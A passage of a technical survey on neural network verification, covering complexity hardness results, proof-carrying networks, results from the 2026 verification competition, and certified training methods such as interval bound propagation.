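Bounding the output directly is also hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant multiple is NP-hard. An algorithm with that guarantee could distinguish a maximum of zero from a positive one, which is already NP-hard.

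Verification can be hard in the worst case even for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons divides its input space into at most about nʰᵈ regions, on each of which it is linear. A verifier can check these regions one by one. For ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is roughly 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. That is far below the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on/off combinations of the 300 neurons, but still too many to check in the worst case. Froese and colleagues proved that, assuming 3-SAT takes exponential time, enumeration is essentially the best possible method in general, so the exponent has to grow with the number of inputs.

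Verification can be hard even for narrow networks. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) considered networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only a few neurons in each layer, but any number of layers. Verification takes polynomial time with one neuron per layer but is NP-complete with four. They encode a whole assignment as one base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so the solution in the table becomes 0.1333. Later layers extract the digits one at a time and test the clauses. It is still open whether widths of two and three are also hard for arbitrary inputs.

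Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer and one output are hard to verify on any input set that contains an open region, however small, so restricting verification to a tiny perturbation radius does not remove the hardness in general. *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that if a network repeatedly receives its own output as input, with no limit on the number of rounds, even approximating its worst output is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every network, however long the algorithm runs.

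### What the theorems leave open

All these results concern the worst case. Their proofs build networks out of formulas, and nobody gets such networks by training on photographs or flight data. Katz and colleagues expected their tool to perform poorly in the worst case but found that its practical performance "can be quite reasonable". On the ACAS Xu networks, the tool could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, which cut the number of cases by a factor of ten or more.

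The theorems also describe how running time grows with the size of the network, so they don't establish how long it takes to verify a particular classifier with 10,000 neurons. A polynomial algorithm can be too slow to use, and a small network can be verified quickly with an exponential one.

Soltanalian (2026) shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that verification can remain hard after independent random noise is added to every parameter. The hardness therefore need not depend on exact coincidences among the weights that the randomness of training could destroy. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of distinguishing formulas that have a solution from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. In the corresponding network, the maximum output lies at least m/60 above or below the safety threshold, where m is the number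 of clauses. The combined effect of the noise also grows with m, but more slowly than this margin if the noise is small enough. With a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) on parameters between −1 and 1, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

A verifier that is fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore solve the original formulas. That would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm, which few people expect. So verification can remain hard even after small random changes to the weights. But the theorem still concerns worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian says it does not predict how long verification takes on trained networks. It also does not rule out polynomial-time verification of networks with few unstable neurons, or with wide margins from training.

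By the test for inherent difficulty, the theorems thus establish half of the case against separate verification. If NP and coNP differ, then for any fixed proof system there are safe networks whose safety has no short proof in that system. The theorems don't show whether gradient descent tends to produce such networks, which is an empirical question.

### When the trainer supplies the proof

The worst-case theorem concerns a verifier that must handle any network it is given. A trainer needs only one good network and can choose one with a short proof. The trainer can also provide that proof, so nobody else has to search for it.

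George Necula proposed this arrangement for ordinary software in the 1990s and called it proof-carrying code. A computer that accepts programs from strangers publishes its safety rules in advance. The programmer sends a proof that the program obeys those rules, and the receiving computer checks the proof with a small checker before running the program. The receiver does not need to trust the programmer or know how they found the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, either the checker rejects the program because the proof no longer fits, or the altered program still obeys the rules.

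For a network, the proof could be a pair of interval bounds for each neuron. A checker would go through the layers once, confirming each pair from the pairs in the layer before, and then compare the output bounds with the specification. This proof is so easy to compute that the receiver could produce it themselves. A proof by branch and bound is longer because it needs a bound for every final case. Checking it is still easier than finding it, because the receiver does not have to decide where to split. Kaulen and colleagues describe certified training as a way to get networks that take less computation to verify.

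The certificate has to be easy to check as well as short. Engineers prove that a controlled system settles at a target state by finding a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls as the system moves. Some now train a second network to serve as this function. *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that when the function is a ReLU network, checking the "positive everywhere else" condition alone is coNP-complete. A trainer who supplies only such a network has therefore replaced one hard verification problem with another.

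Proof-carrying networks also put the burden on the trainer, who has to find parameters that fit the data and come with a proof. Wang's theorem on interval bounds suggests that this search may be hard too. Still, a receiver who has only the parameters is in a weaker position, particularly if the trainer is not trustworthy. Cryptographic results show that an untrusted trainer can build networks that no feasible inspection could show to be safe.

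### What AI provers would change

AI systems now prove hard mathematical theorems, including some that people had failed to prove for decades. So it is less safe to assume that a proof is out of reach just because today's verifiers cannot find it. For example, branch and bound may have to check very many cases for the previous section's network of 20 cancelling pairs, but there is a short proof based on equalities between neurons. An AI prover might find less obvious relations of this kind, and a small checker could confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the prover.

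Success in mathematics may not carry over directly to verifying networks. Most famous theorems have short statements, and people chose to study them partly because they expected the answer to have a reason they could understand. A claim about a network includes every parameter. The largest classifier in the 2026 verification competition has 138 million parameters, and nobody designed their values to have an understandable explanation.

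AI has also contributed by writing verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that vibecheck, a tool by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, came second of 13 in that competition, behind αβ-CROWN. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote it over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The tool combines several established methods with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators call "maybe new". The result suggests that AI can quickly reproduce and combine much of what specialists have built over years, but it does not show that the tool found the kind of short proofs that earlier verifiers had missed.

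A high rank also does not establish that a tool is sound. The organisers usually do not know the correct answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If it cannot, the other tool's answer of "proved" is accepted. An error in a verifier can therefore go unnoticed if no competitor finds the counterexample. Proofs that an independent checker can verify are especially important for code written this quickly, which again favours the proof-carrying approach.

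AI has helped with the limits as well. Soltanalian used language models substantially to explore and check the proof about random noise.

If a safe network has no short safety proof in the chosen proof system, a more capable prover cannot prove it safe in practice, because writing the proof down would take too long. The prover could look for a stronger proof system, but unless NP equals coNP, that system would also have safe networks without short proofs. An AI system with permission to change the parameters could instead look for a different network, with similar accuracy, whose safety has a short proof.

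## What happens when ordinarily trained networks are verified

The complexity theorems do not show how often training produces a network that is hard to verify, so researchers have to measure it. The most informative measurements keep the architecture fixed and change only the training, because otherwise the size or shape of the networks could explain any difference in how hard they are to verify.

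### Ten networks with almost the same accuracy

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seed. They used an ordinary classification loss with weight decay and stopped training each network once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran αβ-CROWN, which has won the annual verification competition every year since 2021, on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over each set of ten networks.

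| Task | Perturbation radius | Images proved robust, mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Clean accuracy barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on the frost task. But the best and worst MNIST networks were up to 83 points apart in the share of images that the verifier proved robust. This fits the argument that minimising the training loss does not tend to produce parameters that make a network provably robust.

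The choice of radius makes the effect look larger than it is, though. On MNIST the mean falls by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so a change of 0.001 near 0.007 moves it by about 30 points. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly a seventh in the radius at which the networks' proofs fail. Le and Cao also count only proofs, so their figures do not separate images with a counterexample from images on which the verifier ran out of time. A seed with few proofs may have produced a less robust network, or one that is just as robust but harder to verify.

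A developer could respond by training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that a random seed that gives good results on one set of images may not do so on new data. They split the 100 images in half and compared each network's results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST, but as low as 0.31 on the frost task. This is a good reason not to assume that the chosen network will do equally well on other images, although the proofs already obtained remain valid.

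Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that reported gains in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and they argue that gains of that size could be luck. But they trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for verifiability may vary much less. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, report certified accuracies on MNIST between 95.96% and 97.08% for three variants of a method that trains for verifiability, with a spread of at most 0.21 points for each variant. Scores this close to 100% have little room to vary, so the small spread is only weak evidence that training for verifiability makes results more stable.

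### Why the bounds are loose

Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, notes that relaxations tend to be imprecise, particularly for networks trained without a robustness goal. The thesis illustrates one cause with a square that is repeatedly rotated by 45 degrees. Interval bounds can only represent upright boxes, and the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square. Each later rotation is applied to the previous box, so the error compounds. After eight rotations, the square is back in its original position, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

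A network's layers can have the same effect, because a weighted sum mixes several neurons as a rotation mixes two coordinates. How much the boxes grow depends on the weights, and the ordinary loss has no term that discourages weights that make them grow quickly.

Splitting the input set recovers some of the lost precision. In a toy network in Durand's thesis, halving the range of one input narrows the computed output range from 0–22 to 2–20. The thesis develops a way to choose which input to split, and the tool PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, includes it. The method is meant for networks with few inputs. For an MNIST image, halving the range of every pixel once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

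### One architecture, three kinds of training

The 2026 competition included a benchmark that compares training methods more directly. The CORA team at the Technical University of Munich used one architecture, described as 7×250 with ReLU, on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each dataset, the team trained one network in the standard way, one with IBP, which lowers a bound computed from intervals, and one with set-based training, which does something similar with more flexible shapes called zonotopes. The competition ran each of 60 specifications on three networks, with an average time limit of 30 seconds. In the table below, an instance counts as proved or refuted if at least one tool settled it.

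| Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Second 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Third 60 | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| All 180 | 26 | 127 | 27 |

Ladner and colleagues' results table lists instances by number, without the dataset or training method, so it does not give a score for each method. When the instances are taken in consecutive groups of three, all 26 proofs are for the third instance in a group. In the first block of 60, tools proved all 20 instances in third position. Of the 20 in first position, they refuted 18 and left two undecided, and of the 20 in second position, they refuted one and left 19 undecided.

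The most likely explanation is that each block is a dataset and each position a training method. Run times support this. One tool, Bright, took about 1.2 seconds to find a counterexample in the first block and about 2.7 seconds in the other two, which would make sense if the first block were MNIST, the dataset with the smallest images. If so, a single training method produced every proof, and for one dataset, changing only the training took the same architecture from no proofs to 20 out of 20. That method was not enough in the second block, where all three networks failed on every image.

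When a proof existed, it was usually easy to find. αβ-CROWN needed about a second for most of the proofs in the first block. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds without splitting, found 21 of the 26. For the 19 undecided instances in second position, attacks found no counterexample and no tool found a proof, much as with the adversarially trained MNIST network in CTBENCH. The time limit was only 30 seconds, so a longer run might have settled some of them.

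### A result that seems to favour adversarial training

In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report that the best training method depends on the dataset. They trained small networks of about 191,000 parameters in three ways and gave a verifier up to 60 seconds for each of 512 test images. The table shows the percentage of images verified at some of the radii they tried.

| Training | MNIST, 0.01 | MNIST, 0.08 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.004 | CIFAR-10, 0.008 |
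|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 | 82 | 13 | 0 |
| IBP | 18 | 78 | 78 | 10 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 30 | 65 | 94 | 80 | 58 |

IBP did best on MNIST at the larger radii, but on CIFAR-10 it did no better than ordinary training, and adversarial training did far better than either. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that practitioners should not always prefer certified training. They attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the size of the images, which have about four times as many input values as MNIST images (3,072 against 784), which they say makes interval bounds useless.

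Their formula does not support that explanation. In it, the width of the bounds is proportional to the number of inputs times the radius times the sizes of the weight matrices. The number of inputs times the radius is about 63 for MNIST at a radius of 0.08, where IBP verified 78% of images, and about 25 for CIFAR-10 at 0.008, where it verified none. With weights of similar size, the CIFAR-10 bounds should have been tighter.

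The training radii were also unequal. On CIFAR-10 the adversarial network was trained at 8/255, or about 0.031, and the IBP network at 2/255, or about 0.008. The largest test radius was about equal to the IBP network's training radius, but only about a quarter of the adversarial network's. A fair comparison would train both at the same radius, or tune each separately.

Better-tuned IBP does work on CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) used IBP at a radius of 2/255 to train a network with about 70% clean accuracy and about 50% certified accuracy at that radius. IBP's results also depend on the choice of network. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports results for ten small MNIST models. With one IBP training schedule, their verified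 error, the share of test images misclassified or not proved robust, ranged from 16% to 35%.

The Veriphi networks also have an unusual architecture that applies the same layers repeatedly. This repetition could make interval bounds grow quickly, as in the example of the turning square. Deshmukh and colleagues limit their conclusions to this architecture and call for experiments that separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of image complexity.

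There are also reasons to doubt the figures. An image that is robust at 0.08 is also robust at 0.01, so the true share of robust images cannot rise with the radius. Yet the share verified for the IBP network on MNIST rises from 18% to 78% as the radius grows. A new random sample of 512 images for each radius cannot explain so large a rise. A certified accuracy of 94% on CIFAR-10 would also require a clean accuracy of at least 94%, which is very unlikely for a network this small. Deshmukh and colleagues give no clean accuracies, and their percentages may count all predictions that stay the same, including wrong ones.

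So Veriphi does not establish that certified training fails on complex images. It is more believable when it reports that adversarial training can make networks much easier to verify at radii well below the one used in training. Training against attacks leaves a wide margin at those smaller radii, so even loose bounds can prove robustness. At larger radii the margin is too narrow for loose bounds, which may be why the verifier failed on the CTBENCH network at 0.1.

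### What verifiers could do in 2026

Verifiers have become much stronger since the first studies of ordinarily trained networks. Some properties of the ACAS Xu networks once took days to check, but three tools can now settle all 186 instances in the competition in less than two minutes each. The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks, 467 networks and 3,373 instances, of which αβ-CROWN settled 94% and Vibecheck 92%.

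Strong and simple tools differ mostly in how many proofs they find. SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as αβ-CROWN (1,007 against 1,182) but far fewer proofs (544 against 1,982). A standard attack is enough to refute most of the false specifications in the competition, but most of the proofs needed more than computing good bounds in a single pass.

These percentages do not show how often a verifier would succeed on a typical network. Almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark with two sentence classifiers of only about 4,000 parameters each. Several image benchmarks leave out the cases that simple bounds could prove, so the remaining cases are harder than average.

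A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. αβ-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. No tool proved any of the 45 specifications for three traffic-sign classifiers. These have at most 1.8 million parameters each, and most of the parameters can only be 1 or −1. The best tool refuted 36 of the specifications, and the other nine remained unresolved.

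The vision transformer benchmark tests two small networks that process an image as a set of patches. Both were trained mainly on adversarial examples, and the benchmark uses 200 images with a perturbation radius of 1/255. A tool called ACT came first, reporting proofs for all 200, while αβ-CROWN came second with 123. ACT may have found a much better method for these networks, but the competition penalised ten of its results on other benchmarks. The benchmark's creators had also removed nearly all images with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal an unsound tool. Until someone independently checks ACT's extra proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

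#### Networks trained for proof can still be hard to verify

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built another benchmark from six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a training method that combines the loss under attack with an interval bound. He first ran αβ-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
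|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Overall, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images, which is enough to leave some comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% for the standard-width CIFAR-10 network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network might be the more robust of the two even though its certified accuracy is lower.

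For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 images from these runs and deliberately included many hard ones. αβ-CROWN had failed on 18 of them with 1,000 seconds, and the competition allowed only six minutes on average. In the competition, αβ-CROWN settled 38 images, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. No other tool proved any. Training for verifiability can therefore make proofs common, but some are still hard and need the best verifiers.

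The number of good verifiers may grow quickly. Vibecheck, the tool that Claude Code wrote, came within five instances of αβ-CROWN on this benchmark. In the main track, it received no penalties for wrong answers, while αβ-CROWN received one and NeuralSAT received 94. If new tools become this easy to build, some of the difficulty that now seems to come from the networks may turn out to come from the tools. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring verifiers in the competition to supply checkable proofs.

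### When training and verification do not match

Separate pipelines can also fail because training and verification target different properties. One competition benchmark uses networks that predict how to run an electric power grid. The specification limits how far a prediction may break constraints such as transmission line capacity, but learning to predict good solutions does not by itself keep the worst violation small. The perturbation and the allowed violation were chosen by checking whether a simple attack could easily break the property, so the specification depended partly on the network's behaviour. Even then, αβ-CROWN found counterexamples in 6 of the 69 instances. It verified 62 others, but only for the chosen tolerances, which may be looser than a grid operator would accept.

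Joint training could fix that mismatch if the loss and the verifier used the same specification, with tolerances that the operator had set in advance. But adversarial training on the right property is not always enough. For the two sentence classifiers in the competition, the creators represented each sentence as a list of 30 numbers and drew a box around its altered versions. They used boxes of this kind for both adversarial training and verification. The best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 specifications and refuted the other 662.

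Those boxes also have a problem that no training method can remove. Some points inside a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample can be harmless. An unanticipated rephrasing may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. Joint training would fit the network to the boxes more closely, but it wouldn't make the boxes closer to what people mean by "the same sentence".

Sometimes the verified network is a substitute for the one in use. A learned index predicts where a database stores a record. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, with a switch that picks which network runs next. Many verifiers cannot handle the switch, so a benchmark for computer systems uses one larger network, trained to replace the tree. αβ-CROWN proved every property in that benchmark, but those proofs do not cover the tree. Joint training would help only if its bounds could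 handle the switch.

#### Real numbers and rounded ones

Rounding causes a different mismatch. To account for it, the competition's earlier rules allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. Suppose f(x) = x, x ranges from 0 to 1, and the specification is f(x) ≤ 1. The specification is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, x = 1.00005 counts as allowed and gives an output above 1. One tool could then prove the specification while another refuted it, and both answers would be valid under the rules.

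Since 2026, a counterexample has had to lie exactly inside the input set. The organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment, and the counterexample overturns another tool's proof only if the output breaks the specification with no tolerance. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the reference run also rounds its results. A borderline counterexample could be valid in that environment and invalid in another.

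Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark designed to expose floating-point errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were wrong. They also cite the 2025 competition, where the same verification could give different answers on different hardware.

Joint training would not solve this problem, because the bounds it lowers usually assume exact arithmetic too. It could help indirectly by leaving a margin much larger than the usual rounding error. But a margin computed in exact arithmetic does not protect against someone who chooses the weights to make rounding errors large, as Szász and colleagues did. That requires a verifier that includes rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers say that it does this on a CPU, but they do not say the same for GPUs, which they use for larger networks.

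## Training against a provable bound

Certified training includes a verifier's bound in the loss, so each training step favours parameters for which that verifier can find a proof. Because the loss then depends on whole sets of inputs and on how the parameters produce the outputs, the first premise of the argument against ordinary training no longer holds.

### Two estimates of the worst case

Take local robustness as the specification, and let B(x) be the box of all inputs that differ from x by at most ε in each pixel. Robust training tries to lower the worst loss in each box:

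min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over x′ in B(xᵢ) of L(f(x′; θ), yᵢ)

Kaulen and colleagues trace this min-max objective to work by Madry and colleagues in 2018. Gradient descent handles the outer minimisation as usual, but solving the inner maximisation exactly is as hard as complete verification, as De Palma notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). Training must solve it for every example at every step, so a run of 60,000 steps with 100 examples each, a typical length for MNIST, would require six million solutions.

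Adversarial and certified training both replace the maximum loss over the box with an estimate, but their estimates err in opposite directions. Adversarial training runs an attack to find an input x_adv in the box and uses the loss there. Since x_adv is only one input in the box, its loss can't exceed the maximum.

Certified training works with margins. For each wrong class j, let mⱼ be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on these margins:

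L = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ))

It grows whenever a margin shrinks. Now let vⱼ be a verifier's lower bound on mⱼ over the whole box. Replacing each margin with its lower bound can only raise the loss, so the true worst case lies between the two estimates:

L(f(x_adv), y) ≤ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) ≤ ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−vⱼ))

We call the right-hand side the verified loss. Lowering it lowers an upper bound on the true worst case, but there is no such guarantee for the left-hand side. A verified loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) also proves that the network is locally robust at x, because every term e^(−vⱼ) is then below 1 and so every vⱼ is positive.

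The drawback is that a loose bound can be far above the true worst case. Training then spends effort preventing errors the network would never make.

### Interval bounds, layer by layer

To compute IBP's limits, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* describes each neuron's range by a centre μ and a radius r, and carries them through the network as follows:

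1. At the input, μ is the image itself and every entry of r is ε.
2. A layer of weighted sums with weights W and constants b gives μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. The lower and upper limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output.
4. The limits give a new centre and radius for the next layer.

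Step 2 uses absolute values because the worst case puts each input at whichever end of its range does the most harm, and a weight's sign affects which end that is, but not how far the sum moves. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2p − 3q + 1, with p between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 2. The input centres are 0.5 and 1, so the sum's centre is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The input radii are also 0.5 and 1, so the sum's radius is 1 + 3 = 4. The sum therefore lies between −5 and 3, and the ReLU's output between 0 and 3.

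At the last layer, IBP subtracts a rival class's score from the correct class's score before computing the bound, because bounding the two scores separately can give a looser result. It does this by merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights. Suppose the correct class scores 2z and the rival scores z, where z is between 1 and 3. Separate bounds give at least 2 for the correct class and at most 3 for the rival, so the guaranteed margin is −1. Subtracting first gives a margin of 2z − z = z, which is at least 1.

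All of this takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Every step also has a gradient, except at isolated points such as zero for the ReLU. The training algorithm can therefore compute how a small change to any weight would change the final bound, just as it does for the ordinary loss.

### The two-neuron example, trained

The network with two cancelling neurons shows what this adds. Let both output terms share a weight a, which starts at 1:

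f(x) = a · ReLU(x) − a · ReLU(x) + 0.4

As before, x ranges from −1 to 1 and the specification is f(x) ≥ 0. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so its centre and radius are both 0.5. The output's centre is 0.5a − 0.5a + 0.4 = 0.4, and for positive a its radius is 0.5a + 0.5a = a. The interval lower bound is therefore 0.4 − a, which is −0.6 at the start.

Training on the ordinary loss cannot improve this bound. The output is 0.4 whatever a is, so the gradient with respect to a is zero on any dataset and a stays at 1. Suppose we add a penalty of max(0, a − 0.4), the amount by which the bound falls short of zero. Its gradient is 1 as long as a is above 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, six steps bring a down to 0.4 without changing the function. The lower bound is then 0, and the proof succeeds.

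Weight decay could also have shrunk these weights, but unlike the penalty on the bound, it would have kept pushing them toward zero after the proof succeeded.

If the two terms have separate weights, a₁ and a₂, the lower bound is 0.4 − a₂ and the penalty acts only on a₂. Once a₂ drops below a₁, the output rises above 0.4 for positive x, and the ordinary loss pushes the weights back toward each other. Both weights still fall, so the penalty makes the network easier to verify while the ordinary loss keeps it accurate. In a real network, the penalty and the ordinary loss can conflict, and this conflict is why certified training loses accuracy.

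### Why the radius has to grow during training

Training on the verified loss alone, at the full radius from the first step, usually fails. Gowal and colleagues instead use a mixture

κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver(x, y)

where L_ver is the verified loss. They change two settings as training proceeds. The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls to 0.5 or 0. The radius ε starts at 0, where the verified loss equals the ordinary loss, and rises to its target. In their MNIST runs, both changes begin after 2,000 steps and take 10,000 steps. For CIFAR-10 they begin after 5,000 steps and take 50,000, half of the whole run. The final training radius can be larger than the radius at which the network will be tested. For CIFAR-10 it was 10% larger.

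The growing radius is essential. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks without it on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. That is exactly the share of ones among the test digits, so the best of these networks had probably learned to answer "1" to everything. A constant answer is perfectly robust and very simple to verify, so training can easily settle on one once the bounds are too loose to be useful.

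Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out why the bounds are so bad at the start. If each neuron in a layer has n inputs, an untrained layer multiplies the average width of the intervals by

(n/2) · (average absolute weight)

The half comes from the ReLU, which halves the width on average. Standard ways of choosing the starting weights keep ordinary signals at a steady size by relying on positive and negative terms in a weighted sum to mostly cancel. Radii are calculated by adding up absolute values, so nothing cancels. With Xavier initialisation, a common default, the factor is √n/4. This is 6 for a 3×3 convolution over 64 channels (n = 576) and about 45 for the largest layer in Shi and colleagues' experiments (n = 32,768).

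They also found that IBP training switches too many neurons off. A neuron that is off for the whole box outputs zero, so its interval has no width and doesn't loosen the bounds in later layers. The verified loss therefore rewards switching neurons off, but a network with too many dead neurons has little capacity to classify inputs. Increasing ε quickly makes this problem worse.

Shi and colleagues made three changes:

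- They draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1.
- They add batch normalisation to every layer. This rescales each neuron's input to a stable mean and variance, and it centres the bounds near zero, so that fewer neurons are off for the whole box.
- While ε is rising, they add penalties for loose bounds and for an imbalance between neurons that are on and off.

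The first two interact, since batch normalisation rescales the layers and can weaken the effect of the new starting weights. They report that it doesn't cancel the effect. With all three changes, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in 160 passes through the data, whereas an earlier method had used 2,000 and raised the radius over 900 of them. Across their comparisons, the total computation for training fell by a factor of 20 to 60. So most of the long schedule came from borrowing settings from ordinary training rather than from training against a bound itself. Kaulen and colleagues note that all the leading methods now use this regularisation, although they still raise ε gradually.

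By the end of a successful run, the network has adapted to the bound. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with an exact solver on their trained networks. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3, 8.21% of the test images were either misclassified or not proved robust by IBP. The solver, with up to ten minutes per image, reduced this to 8.05%.

### Tighter bounds inside the loss

Intervals ignore every relation between neurons, so an obvious alternative is to train on a bound that keeps some of these relations. Wong and Kolter did this in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), before IBP became the standard method. The "adversarial polytope" is the set of all final-layer outputs the network can produce from inputs in the box. Its shape is complicated, so they enclose it in a larger convex set.

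The enclosure uses the triangle relaxation. If the input z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above, then

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With these constraints, finding the smallest possible margin is a linear program. Any feasible solution to its dual, a companion problem, gives a lower bound on that margin. Wong and Kolter therefore use a formula to pick one feasible dual solution instead of solving the program. This gives a guaranteed bound, though perhaps not the best one. In the two-neuron example the bound is 0.4 − a/2, so training could stop at a = 0.8, with a network that interval bounds still cannot verify.

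Their bound can also help detect attacks on a deployed network. If someone alters an image within the perturbation radius and the predicted class changes, the box around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently. No sound bound can then prove robustness for the altered image. A system that flags every input it can't prove robust will therefore catch all such attacks, along with some harmless images.

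The method is slow because it needs limits l and u for every neuron and computes each of them with the same procedure as the final margin. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training data for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP took 3.5, adversarial training took 8.5, and a later version of Wong and Kolter's method, which already included a shortcut, took two minutes.

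#### A network that learns to verify

*Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) introduces predictor-verifier training, which aims to get tight bounds without solving an optimisation problem for each example. The method trains two networks together, a predictor that classifies images and a verifier that outputs numbers used to compute a bound.

Let g be a rival's score minus the correct class's score, so that a positive g means a wrong answer. The true worst case is the largest g that the network can produce, subject to each layer's values following from those of the layer before: zₖ₊₁ = hₖ(zₖ), where hₖ is the layer's function. Dvijotham and colleagues drop these equations and charge a price λₖ for breaking them:

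ζ(λ) = max over z₀, z₁, …, z_K of [ g(z_K) + Σₖ λₖ · (zₖ₊₁ − hₖ(zₖ)) ]

The values in each layer now range freely within their interval bounds. In any real run of the network, every bracket in the sum is zero and the expression equals the real g. The maximum is taken over a set that includes all real runs, so ζ(λ) is at least as large as the true worst case for every λ. If ζ(λ) is negative for even one λ, the network is robust. The maximum is easy to compute because the expression splits into separate terms for each layer's values.

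The best prices give the tightest bound, and finding them normally takes an optimisation for every example. The verifier network predicts them instead, from the predictor's neuron values and the correct label. Both networks then follow the gradient of one loss, here with κ as the weight on fitting the data:

κ · L(f(x), y) + (1 − κ) · S(ζ(λ))

S is an increasing function, which Gowal and colleagues describe as the softplus, S(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). The verifier network lowers the loss by tightening the bound, and the predictor lowers it by becoming easier to bound. For MNIST and SVHN, the best results came from giving the data-fitting term no weight, since a low bound already requires correct answers.

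Nobody has to trust the verifier network, because a bad prediction loosens the bound but can't make it false. The dual variables the verifier predicts are a certificate in the sense of proof-carrying code, and checking them takes time proportional to the size of the predictor.

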